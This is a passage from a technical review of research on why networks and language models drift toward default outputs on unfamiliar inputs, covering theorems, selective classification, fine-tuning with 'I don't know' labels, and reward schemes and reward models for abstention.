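These measurements show that the features shrink as the outputs approach the OCS, but they don't fully establish that the shrinking causes the change in outputs. A more direct test would be to enlarge the features of distant inputs to the size typical of familiar inputs and see whether the network becomes confident again.

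### What the theorems prove

Kang and colleagues also prove results for a simplified network with many layers that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The network uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It has no biases at first, and every input is a vector of length at most one. Training takes infinitely small steps and brings the loss on the training data to zero.

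Their first result is that familiar inputs must have large features. The network classifies every training example with some margin, which means its output is at least a certain distance on the correct side of zero. If the weights aren't too large, they can't turn small features into large outputs. With enough training data, new inputs from the same source must therefore also have fairly large features on average, at every layer.

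The theorem about OOD inputs depends on a known tendency of this kind of training, which is to find a solution with small weights. In a deep and wide network, the smallest weights that do the job have almost all of their effect in a single direction per layer. The theorem says that if the features of OOD inputs at any layer have an average size of at most $\epsilon$ in that direction, the average size of the final output is at most about

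$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants.

The formula as printed is too loose to show a collapse of the output, which is how Kang and colleagues interpret it. As the network gets deeper, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, not 0, and the outputs on training examples are only guaranteed to have a size of at least 1. An intermediate step in the proof uses a tighter expression of the form $\sqrt{c^{2/L}(L+1)/L - 1}$, which does approach 0 with depth, so the argument can probably show a collapse. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible solution with small weights, but the earlier results it builds on guarantee only a solution that meets some necessary conditions for being the best.

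The larger gap is that the theorem assumes features that miss the important direction, without proving that OOD inputs have such features. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that they do because training never adjusted the network for those inputs, and rely on their measurements to support this.

A final theorem shows that if the last layer has a single added bias, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If seven of these examples are labelled +1 and three are labelled −1, the bias is positive. So if the closest examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias favours the same class as the OCS. But the theorem doesn't determine the size of the bias or when the closest examples will be representative.

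### Using the drift to make a network abstain

If developers can predict what a network will output on distant inputs, they can try to choose a loss that makes that output safe. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with selective classification, in which a system either names a class or abstains. A correct class scores +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0.

One way to build such a system is to train a network to predict the reward for each option and then pick the option with the highest prediction. In CIFAR10, each of the ten classes is correct for a tenth of the images. The average reward for naming any given class is therefore

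$$\tfrac{1}{10}(+1) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-4) = -3.5.$$

The network was trained with squared error, so its OCS is the average reward for each option, which is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. On a familiar image, it should predict a reward of about +1 for the correct class and choose that class. On a very unfamiliar image, it should predict about −3.5 for every class and abstain.

The model would start to abstain well before it reached the OCS. Suppose its predicted reward for the correct class moves in a straight line from +1 to −3.5. The prediction falls below zero 22% of the way along. With these rewards, a prediction of zero corresponds to an 80% chance of being right, and naming a class is worthwhile only above that.

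The other way is to train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy to predict the best option. For every training image, the best option is to name the correct class, so "abstain" never appears as a label and has a probability of zero in the OCS. The classifier therefore keeps naming classes however strange the image is. If its answers on very strange images were no better than chance, it would average −3.5.

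Kang and colleagues compared the two systems on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. Both earned about the same reward on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and outperformed the classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. They also built a third system, which had the unfair advantage of using the shifted test data to adjust its confidence and the reward rules to work out the best threshold for abstaining. The reward predictor's performance was much closer to this system's than to the ordinary classifier's.

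The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary classifier. Its probabilities may also drift towards 10% per class, which would be a useful warning, but a rule that always picks the most likely class ignores it. The classifier could use that warning if it abstained whenever its highest probability was below 80%. Kang and colleagues argue that two systems with similar results on familiar images can behave very differently on strange ones because their losses have different OCSs. They don't claim that their method is the best available.

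The method also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With ten equally common classes, abstaining is the best constant choice only if the penalty is more than one ninth of the reward for a correct answer. If the penalty were 0.1 and the reward 1, naming a class blindly would earn 0.01 on average, and the same drift would lead the network to guess. The same calculation applies to abstention rewards for language models.

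### Where the pattern fails

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which outputs moved away from the OCS. In the first, they made adversarial images by changing handwritten digits to increase a classifier's loss as much as possible. These images had a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the classifier's outputs were further from the OCS. The features were also larger than usual in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that this method pushes the images' features into the directions that the weights use most.

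The other exception involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its outputs towards the OCS, as expected, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away from it. The network estimated higher ages for noisier faces, and the features in one of its internal layers were larger for noisy faces but smaller for blurred ones. Kang and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

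Both exceptions fit the proposed mechanism quite well, because the outputs moved away from the OCS when the features grew. But they also show that strangeness alone doesn't predict what a network will do. Noise made pictures of cars less informative to one network and made another predict older ages for faces. A network falls back on its default when an input lacks the patterns it uses, and a very strange input can still contain them. Kang and colleagues conclude that they can't yet say which kinds of shift reliably lead to the OCS.

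### Why other work predicts overconfidence

Older work on ReLU networks reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the main results. Hein and colleagues (2019) showed that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data, and Xu and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a simple ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin.

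A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at a finite number of bends. Far enough out in any direction, there are no more bends, and the last piece continues forever. Suppose two classes have equal scores at the origin, and the first class's score grows by 0.1 more than the second's for every unit of distance. Moving the input farther away is then enough to raise the first class's probability from 73% at a distance of 10 to 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100.

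Rocha and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compute $x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3. Above $x = 3$, a ReLU network roughly followed the line $6x - 9$, so at $x = 6$ it gave about 27, when the true answer is 36. The output of a network with GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, also kept growing in both directions. At 200 and −200 it was about 1,100 and 1,180, when the true answer is 40,000.

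They also trained a network with the sigmoid function, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs. This network did approach a constant on each side, but the constants were about 20 and 23. If the training values are evenly spread, the OCS for squared error is the mean of $x^2$, which is 3. A network can therefore settle on a constant output far from the OCS, so levelling off isn't enough to support Kang and colleagues' hypothesis.

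Of their 15 GELU networks, which varied in width, 14 had outputs that kept growing in both directions. In the other, every unit happened to respond only to increasing values of $x$, so as $x$ became very negative, the units' outputs approached zero and the network's output returned to the bias. This is a very simple case of the mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose, in which the biases determine the output once nothing else is active.

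Rocha and colleagues think each set of results is correct for a different kind of network. Probabilities can't grow without limit, normalisation layers control the size of the features, and very distant inputs with many dimensions can reduce a network's output to little more than its bias. A network without normalisation that predicts a number from a single input has none of these restraints. They therefore limit their claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

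This explains only part of the disagreement. The bounds on probabilities still allow 100%, which is the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described. Kang and colleagues also found the same trends in their networks without normalisation, and their Gaussian networks' outputs could grow without limit.

The type of distance probably matters more. The results about straight lines concern inputs that keep growing, such as a photograph with every pixel multiplied by 100, which would no longer be a valid photograph. The shifted images that Kang and colleagues used are strange in their content, not in their overall size, and their theorems allow only inputs with a length of at most one. In the simplified network without biases, doubling the size of an input exactly doubles the output. The network could therefore output almost zero for a strange input of normal size and still become very confident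 if the same input were made large enough.

Rocha and colleagues don't find a drift to the OCS especially reassuring. They argue that in both cases the network has failed to learn the rule behind the data. They add that a plausible average could be more dangerous than a wildly wrong number because it is less likely to make anyone suspicious.

### Whether the features of strange inputs really shrink

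Later studies disagree about whether OOD inputs have smaller features, which is one part of the mechanism. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they do in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. They trained a network on CIFAR10 with ordinary cross-entropy and gave it pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The features of these pictures clustered near zero.

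To plot the features, Ding and colleagues reduced the last set of them from the usual 512 numbers for this type of network to two. With ten classes arranged around a centre in a plane, the centre may be the only place left for a picture that resembles none of them. The result might be less clear in a network of normal width.

They also measured the biases in the final layers of standard image networks and found that their overall size was between 0.05 and 0.35. If the features at this layer shrank to zero, biases of this size would make the most likely class at most about 1.6 times as probable as the least likely one. If the training classes are equally common, such a prediction is close to the OCS.

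Müller and Hein (2025) argue in *Mahalanobis++* that smaller features for unfamiliar images aren't a general rule. They note that earlier reports of small features came mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. In a study of 44 public ImageNet models, they found that OOD images can have larger features than familiar ones.

They also found that the size of the features depends on things other than familiarity. In one modern network, it varied widely between classes and even between training images of the same class. Pictures of a single plain colour often had small features, probably because they gave the network so little to respond to. When Müller and Hein rescaled all features to the same size, so that they differed only in direction, one standard method of detecting OOD images improved in 41 of the 44 models.

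Larger features can be consistent with the mechanism, because the output depends on the part of the features that the next layer's weights use, not on their total size. In the layer with weights of 2 and 0, an input with features of 0.5 and 6 still produces only 1.5, although its features are about twice as large as those of the familiar input. Kang and colleagues measured the size after multiplication by the weights, so their results and Müller and Hein's could both be right. But the size of the features alone doesn't reliably indicate that a network's output will be close to the OCS.

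Müller and Hein also tested confidence more directly. For each model, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 58.9% of the images in NINCO, a set checked to contain none of the ImageNet classes, passed it too. Because the threshold was low, many of the NINCO images that passed may still have received less confident answers than a typical familiar image. Even so, the result suggests that the drift towards the OCS is often slight for natural photographs of unknown things.

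This shift also differs in kind from those that Kang and colleagues tested, in which every image still belonged to a training class. A photograph of an unknown animal may have fur, eyes and a background like those in the training images, and so produce strong features in the usual directions.

*Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) gives conditions under which the features of unfamiliar classes do shrink. The paper covers networks that learn several tasks in sequence and forget the earlier ones. Late in training, a classifier often reaches neural collapse, where all training images of a class have nearly the same features and the last layer's weights line up with each class's average features. From then on, training changes the features only in the directions that separate the current classes.

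They define a class as OOD if its average features have no component in those directions. The average then lies entirely in directions that training no longer maintains. Weight decay, a common rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually shrinks this average toward zero. Each step multiplies the average by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the values Ding and colleagues used at the start of training, the average would halve about every 13,900 steps.

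This definition assumes that unfamiliar inputs have almost no component in the directions the network uses, which Kang and colleagues could only hypothesise. Lanzillotta and colleagues offer some evidence for it. When they trained a network on new CIFAR100 classes without showing it the old ones again, the averages for the old classes soon had almost no component in the active directions. The averages for classes the network had never seen also had almost none.

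The theorem covers only the average features of a class. The spread around that average doesn't shrink to zero unless the averages of the current classes also move closer together. Individual images from an unfamiliar class can therefore still have large features in the active directions and get confident answers, even when the class average is close to zero.

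## Controlled experiments on language models: changing the labels of unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested whether a language model falls back on a blind guess learned from its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same kind of questions, changed the labels of the unfamiliar ones from copy to copy, and compared the copies' answers to new questions. If the hypothesis is right, the copies should behave alike on familiar questions and differently on unfamiliar ones.

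The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. They sorted held-out questions by unfamiliarity score and tracked how each copy's answers changed as the score increased. They did this for MMLU and for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers.

### Moving the guess to B and C

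For MMLU, the unfamiliarity score is the base model's cross-entropy loss on the correct option. Kang and colleagues counted a training question as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, meaning the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. They made half of the training questions familiar and half unfamiliar. MMLU has no training set, so they trained on its test questions and tested on its validation questions.

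They compared two models. For the "even" model, the labels in both halves of the data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the "B/C" model, the familiar half was the same, but the unfamiliar labels were 50% B and 50% C. The B/C data has the same proportions as the worked example in the theory section, so the same two predictions apply to new unfamiliar questions. B and C should get 50% each under the blind guess and 37.5% each under the OCS.

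The results are split by whether the correct answer is A, B, C or D, because even a model that answered every question perfectly would give each letter about 25% on average. On questions whose answer is A, a model that knows the answer gives A a high probability, while a model that falls back on a default does not.

On familiar questions, both models gave higher probabilities to the correct answer. As the questions became less familiar, the even model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the B/C model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. So when the correct answer was A, the B/C model's predictions moved from the right letter towards two wrong ones. This preference came from the labels on fine-tuning questions that the base model could not answer confidently, not from anything in the test questions.

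The result distinguishes less clearly between the blind guess and the OCS. Kang and colleagues show the probabilities as curves, not in a table, and claim only that the predictions "approached" the distribution of the unfamiliar labels. That fits the blind guess better, but the OCS also favours B and C, and a drop in the probability of A from 25% to 12.5% would also move the predictions towards that distribution. TriviaQA provides a cleaner test of the two predictions.

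A base model that knew nothing about a question would give each option 25%, for a score of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A higher score means that the correct option got less than 25%. The questions with the highest scores, which count as the least familiar, are therefore ones where the base model leaned towards a wrong option. This isn't quite the situation that the hypothesis describes.

Averaging over questions can hide whether a model is unsure or confidently guessing. An unsure model might give each of the four letters 25% on every question, while a confidently guessing one might put 100% on a single letter each time, choosing each letter equally often. Both would average 25% per letter, but the standard deviation would be zero for the unsure model and about 43 percentage points for the confident one. The plots include error bars for the standard deviation, but Kang and colleagues don't discuss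 them. Their account of the result concerns the average over many questions and can't be read as a description of each one.

How the unfamiliar labels came to be half B and half C also matters. In a figure caption in the 2024 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues describe them as sampled from that distribution (though the caption says B and D, while the text says B and C). If they drew the labels at random, only about one in four would have been correct. The B/C model would then have been trained to give wrong answers even to questions where the base model had given the right answer a probability of up to 70%. This might make the default override weak knowledge more readily than it would after training on true labels, but it wouldn't weaken the conclusion that the labels cause the default.

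The 2024 version used a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.36, so a question was unfamiliar only if its score corresponded to a probability below about 50%. The reported pattern was the same, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on the threshold. However, the two versions may also compute the score differently. The appendix of the earlier version bases it on the model's top answer, not the correct answer, so a question the model confidently gets wrong counts as familiar.

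### "I don't know" in the right places and at random

For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

- The true-answer model had the correct answer as the label for every question.
- The targeted model had the correct answer for familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
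- The random-label model had as many "I don't know" labels as the targeted model, but on randomly chosen questions. The rest had correct answers.

The true-answer and targeted models both answered most familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the true-answer model gave more wrong answers, and the targeted model said "I don't know" more often. Kang and colleagues report that the random-label model's predictions did not vary with unfamiliarity. They presumably mean how often it abstained, because the answers it gave must have been wrong more often on unfamiliar questions.

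The argument depends mostly on the comparison with the random-label model, which rules out at least two other explanations for the targeted model's behaviour. The targeted model might have said "I don't know" simply because it had seen the phrase so often in training. Or the base model might already have been able to tell when it was unsure, and only needed a few examples to learn that abstaining was allowed. In either case, the random-label model should also have started to abstain on unfamiliar questions, since it had seen the phrase just as often. It should at least have abstained more often as the questions got harder, but it didn't. A model seems to need training examples that pair abstention with unfamiliar questions.

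The same comparison distinguishes the blind guess from the OCS, which the B/C experiment did only weakly. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 training questions, 400 of them unfamiliar.

| Model | "I don't know" labels on the 600 familiar questions | "I don't know" labels on the 400 unfamiliar questions | Abstention on new unfamiliar questions if the default is the blind guess | The same if the default is the OCS |
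|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted | 0 | 400 | 100% | 40% |
| Random-label | 240 | 160 | 40% | 40% |

"I don't know" is equally common in the training sets of the targeted and random-label models, so if the models fell back on the OCS, they would abstain equally often on questions they knew nothing about. The blind guess predicts a large difference, and the reported results show one. The results also fit the blind guess's prediction for the random-label model on familiar questions. In that model's training set, 40% of the labels are "I don't know" for familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so the best it can do is abstain at the same rate on everything.

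Kang and colleagues write that their models differ only in the unfamiliar examples, which is true of the true-answer and targeted models. But the random-label model also had "I don't know" labels on familiar questions and correct answers on some unfamiliar ones. Comparing it with the targeted model shows that it matters whether the abstention labels fall on unfamiliar questions, but not how accurately they have to be placed. Training more models with, say, 10% or 20% of the abstention labels misplaced would help to answer that. The MMLU experiment has no equivalent control, in which a random half of the questions would have the B and C labels.

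Another worry is that the unfamiliarity score comes from the base model's mistakes. A question that the base model usually gets wrong is likely to stay wrong after fine-tuning, so the rise in the true-answer model's errors is partly built into the measure. The 2024 version avoids this problem by scoring the TriviaQA test questions by how many documents mention the people or things in them, using a public text collection that Kang and colleagues consider representative of Llama 2's pretraining data. A model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers to questions about rarely mentioned people or things, and one trained with relabelling gave more "I don't know" responses to them. The 2024 version doesn't include the random-label model, so the most informative comparison still depends on the score from the base model's mistakes.

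### Repetitions on other models

Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments, but not the MMLU ones, on Mistral 7B, an open model from another developer, and report similar behaviour. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to Llama 2, but the two models are the same size and came out in the same year.

No one seems to have published a repetition of all three TriviaQA conditions on a newer or larger language model, or on a model that answers questions about images. The closest experiment is in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), which used three Llama 3 models and three Qwen3 models with one to eight billion parameters. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment changed an existing default instead of creating one. Asaria and colleagues trained the models on 700 questions from PopQA and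 TriviaQA and tested them on another 700 that involved none of the same people or things.

They trained each model in several ways. In one, the labels were the model's own answers to every question. In another, they replaced the model's wrong answers with "I'm not sure". In a third, they replaced the answers to which the model had given a low average probability, right or wrong. The table shows how many of each model's answers were wrong, excluding questions on which it abstained.

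| Model | Before training | Own answers as labels | "I'm not sure" where wrong | "I'm not sure" where unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 74.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 55.3% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% |

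In all six models, changing the labels on the unfamiliar training questions changed the response to new unfamiliar questions, as the hypothesis predicts. In a smaller preliminary test, Asaria and colleagues gave the low-confidence questions extra weight in training but still used answers as their labels. That model still answered nearly everything and was wrong about as often as before. Extra training on difficult questions therefore didn't produce caution unless the labels were cautious. But there was no random-label control and only one training run per condition, so this is only a partial replication.

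The lower error rates also came with many fewer correct answers. The low-confidence version of Llama 3.1 8B answered just 38% of the questions. Assuming the original model answered all of them, correct answers fell from about 56% of the questions to 32%, while wrong answers fell from about 45% to 6%. The model therefore avoided roughly 1.6 wrong answers for each correct one it lost. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of about seven to one, presumably from a setting in which the models abstained less. In the setting shown in the table, the default clearly spread to many questions the models could have answered.

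Placing the "I'm not sure" labels by correctness and placing them by confidence gave results that were too close to tell apart. Labelling by correctness teaches the model to abstain on its confident mistakes, whereas labelling by confidence teaches it to repeat them. If models could learn to recognise a confident mistake, labelling by correctness should have worked better. A likely explanation is that models learn to abstain on new questions when they lack confidence, which doesn't help when they have firmly learned something false. But the confidence intervals overlapped and there were only 700 test questions, so a modest advantage for labelling by correctness could easily have gone unnoticed.

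Fine-tuning for general use involves much longer and more varied answers than these. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They split long, human-written training answers into single claims. They judged how familiar each claim was to the model by comparing the probability it gave to wordings with the same meaning with the probability it gave to wordings that contradicted the claim. They then removed the least familiar quarter of the claims and had another language model rewrite the rest as fluent answers. If every claim in an answer was unfamiliar, the new label was an apology that gave no information.

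After training on the original answers from LFRQA, a set of long answers on seven subject areas, 50.2% of the claims in Llama's biographies were true. Training on the rewritten answers instead raised this to 70.5%, and raised Qwen's share from 49.6% to 54.4%. Wu and colleagues also varied the amount and mixture of training data and tested descriptions of things that have no Wikipedia page. The share of true claims rose in all 32 comparisons. Neither test task appeared in the training data, which suggests that unfamiliar training material also influences answers to questions from outside its own collection.

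But this experiment mostly removes unfamiliar material instead of relabelling it. The rewritten answers are also shorter, so some of the improvement may come from length alone, as in the Edith Wilson example. Llama's answers became less informative in every setting, while the results for Qwen were mixed. The equivalent of the random-label control would be to remove a random quarter of the claims and see how much of the improvement remains.

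All of these experiments used English data, so they don't show whether an abstention default learned in one language carries over to another. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters. A larger model knows more, so fewer of its fine-tuning examples will be unfamiliar, and those that remain will be more obscure. The smaller gain for Qwen2.5 14B than for Llama 3.1 8B might be an early sign of this, although the two models differ in more than size.

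### Questions the model partly knows

The hypothesis concerns questions about which a model knows nothing relevant, but the experiments necessarily include many about which it knows something. In the MMLU experiment, a question counted as unfamiliar even if the base model gave the correct option a 65% probability. In the TriviaQA experiment, the targeted model learned to say "I don't know" to questions that the base model had answered correctly in up to 5 of 12 attempts.

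Chance also affects how these questions are classified. If the base model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, more than six of its 12 answers will be wrong about 39% of the time, and the question will count as unfamiliar. If the chance is 40%, the question will still count as familiar about a third of the time. Two questions the model knows equally well can therefore get opposite labels. Near the threshold the labels are partly random, as they are for the random-label model, and the best response a model can learn there is a mixture of answering and abstaining.

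The earlier scoring calculation shows how weak knowledge and a default might combine. In it, B and C had a fixed score of 0, A and D had a fixed score of −3, and solid knowledge added 6 to the score of the correct letter. Suppose that a half-learned fact adds only 3. If the correct answer is B, the model gives it a probability of 95%. If the correct answer is A, its score only equals those of B and C, and each of the three gets about 33%. The half-learned fact is therefore enough to make the model favour the correct answer only when the default already does. If the default is "I don't know", which is never the correct answer, it works against every half-learned fact. This may partly explain why the models trained by Asaria and colleagues gave up so many correct answers.

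Averages are least informative for moderately unfamiliar questions. A model that abstains in half of its responses to them might abstain every time on half of the questions and never on the others, which would mean that it sharply separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Or it might have an even chance of abstaining on each question, so a user who asked again after an "I don't know" would often get an answer, which might well be wrong. Sampling several responses to each question and reporting each question's results separately would show which of these is closer to the truth.

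One way to deal with the middle range is to leave it out of training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a method that trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the boundary between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. Fine-tuning then uses only the questions farthest from that boundary, with correct answers as labels for those the model can answer and "I don't know" for those it can't. This avoids the nearly random labels around the boundary. But the model gets no direct training on partly familiar questions, so its responses to them depend on how it generalises from the two extremes.

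*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps these questions and gives each training example a knowledge score based on several sampled answers. The score sets how much the example counts in training. Only examples with a score of zero get an "I don't know" marker, which comes after the answer instead of replacing it. The drawback is that many questions the model nearly always gets wrong have no marker, because it answered them correctly at least once.

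Kaplan and colleagues have evidence that a default learned from unfamiliar questions need not spread to well-known ones. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, which were necessarily unfamiliar, and checked whether accuracy on known facts declined. When the invented names resembled real ones, accuracy fell sharply as the number of invented facts grew. When the names were random strings of characters, it hardly fell, even with a million invented facts. Training on unfamiliar questions evidently doesn't by itself reduce accuracy on familiar ones. But random strings look so unlike ordinary names that the model could easily tell the two kinds of question apart, which would be harder with real but obscure names.

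A question can also be difficult even when the model is familiar with each fact it requires. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this with 2,925 questions, each asking a model to choose between two similar scientists. Each description fitted both scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and the models made many of these errors despite answering separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. An unfamiliarity score would classify such a question as unfamiliar, because it measures only whether the model fails. Labelling the question "I don't know" would then teach the model to abstain when it has all the facts and needs to combine them better.

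## Controlled experiments with rewards: guessing, abstaining and reward models

In reinforcement learning, rewards take the place of labels, so developers who want a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions have to decide how much to reward "I don't know" compared with a right or wrong answer. Kang and colleagues tested whether this choice determines what the model says when it is uncertain.

Kang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. The model samples responses to a batch of questions, and PPO compares each response's reward with an estimate of the expected reward for that question. It makes responses that scored above the estimate more likely and those that scored below it less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, because a large step based on a few lucky samples could damage the model. Developers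 often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kang and colleagues used no such penalty on MMLU and a mild one on TriviaQA.

### How much a guess is worth

Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The penalising scheme also gave −3 for abstaining, while the neutral scheme gave 0. The model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E, on MMLU and by responding "I don't know" on TriviaQA.

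If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining earns −3 | Better choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.95 | Answer, by 0.05 | Abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer, by 1.25 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Answer, by 3 | Equal |
| 90% | 1.5 | Answer, by 4.5 | Answer |

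A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under the penalising scheme but worse than the 0 under the neutral scheme. To maximise its reward, a model that knows nothing about a question should therefore guess under the first scheme and abstain under the second. More generally, answering is better under the penalising scheme whenever there is any chance of being right, but under the neutral scheme only when the model is more than 60% confident.

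*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the general rule. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Halving the rewards in the neutral scheme gives a $\lambda$ of 1.5, and therefore the same 60% threshold.

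This is slightly stricter than the supervised experiment on TriviaQA, which counted a question as familiar if the base model got it right in at least half of its attempts. A model that is right half the time loses 0.5 points on average by answering, so the neutral scheme favours abstaining on some of these familiar questions.

The penalising scheme works less clearly on open questions than on multiple choice. A blind guess at a trivia answer is almost never right, so it earns close to −3, about the same as abstaining. On the least familiar questions, the model has almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

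### What the models did

Each run started from a model that Kang and colleagues had already fine-tuned to abstain part of the time. They trained the MMLU model to abstain by choosing E 50% of the time and the TriviaQA model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, with correct answers for the rest. This matters because reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so a reward for abstaining has no effect on a model that never abstains.

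Models trained with either scheme favoured the correct answer on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the penalising scheme guessed more and those trained with the neutral scheme abstained more. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B. They plot the results but give no rates.

Both schemes apply to every question, so the experiment isolates the unfamiliar ones less directly than relabelling does. But both schemes favour answering when a model has more than a 60% chance of being right, and they favour different responses only below that level. The difference in behaviour therefore most likely comes from questions the model was unsure about.

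The guessing on TriviaQA needs a further explanation, because the penalising scheme gives a hopeless guess almost the same reward as an abstention. But on a question it knows well, the model loses nearly 5 points by abstaining. It may have learned from such questions to stop abstaining altogether. In that case, familiar questions partly shaped its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, an influence the blind-guess hypothesis doesn't include.

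Kang and colleagues don't specify which questions had abstention labels in the starting models' training data. If the unfamiliar ones did, the starting models already abstained where they should, and the neutral scheme had little left to change. The penalising scheme would then have had to reverse a default the model had already learned, which would make its effect more impressive.

### Reward models have defaults too

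For many tasks, checking every response during training is too slow or expensive, so developers train a reward model to predict a score from a prompt and a response. A reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model itself, so it also has to score responses that involve facts it hasn't learned.

Kang and colleagues trained simple reward models to give 1 to a correct response and 0 to an incorrect one. They compared two training sets. In both, half of the familiar examples were correct responses and half were incorrect. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in one set and all incorrect in the other. For MMLU, they made incorrect responses by choosing a wrong letter at random. For TriviaQA, they used wrong answers generated by Llama 2 7B or by GPT-2, a much older and weaker model.

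The reward models could distinguish right from wrong responses to familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the scores for both right and wrong responses moved towards 1 if the model's unfamiliar training examples were all correct, and towards 0 if they were all incorrect. The first kind of reward model would therefore give a high score to almost any answer to a sufficiently obscure question.

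These are the scores expected from a blind guess. If half of the training examples were unfamiliar, the OCS would be 0.75 for one reward model and 0.25 for the other.

The design is extreme because the reward model can predict the label of an unfamiliar example perfectly just by detecting that it is unfamiliar. Ordinary data would contain both correct and incorrect unfamiliar responses, so the default score would lie between 0 and 1.

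### Why overrated mistakes do more harm

Long responses need a reward that reflects many facts at once. Kang and colleagues give +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. Leaving a fact out earns 0, so including it raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The reward can therefore teach a model to leave out uncertain facts, without anyone writing a suitably cautious biography for it to copy.

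This works only if the scores are accurate enough. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model does more harm by overrating false facts than by underrating true ones. Suppose a language model writes ten facts about an obscure person, of which two are true and eight are false. The correct reward is $2 \times 2 - 8 \times 3 = -20$. If the reward model scores all ten as true, the response gets +20, and training encourages more responses like it. If it scores all ten as false, the response gets −30, and training encourages the language model to leave them all out.

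The best response would contain only the two true facts and earn 4 points. Leaving everything out would score 4 points less than this, and including all ten facts would score 24 less. If eight of the facts were true and two were false, leaving everything out would be worse than including everything, because it would lose 16 points rather than 6. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for unfamiliar subjects, where most of the model's claims are likely to be false.

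Training can also make overrating worse over time, because responses scored too high become more frequent and those scored too low become rarer. In the 2024 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues relate this to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions. Earlier work in that field had found that overestimated rewards were a common cause of failure.

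*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compares accurate and lenient scoring on PopQA. A Qwen model trained with rewards based on an answer key abstained on 38% of questions and answered 16% incorrectly. When another Qwen model judged the answers without a key, the trained model abstained on only 17% and answered 33% incorrectly. Both runs gave the same credit for "I don't know", but the lenient judge also rewarded many wrong answers.

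A stricter judge reduced wrong answers to 4%, but the model abstained on 63% of questions and answered 33% correctly, compared with 50% under the lenient judge. Leniency did less harm in some pairings of model and judge. A Llama model trained with a judge from the OLMo family did almost as well as one trained with the answer key.

### Building a conservative reward model

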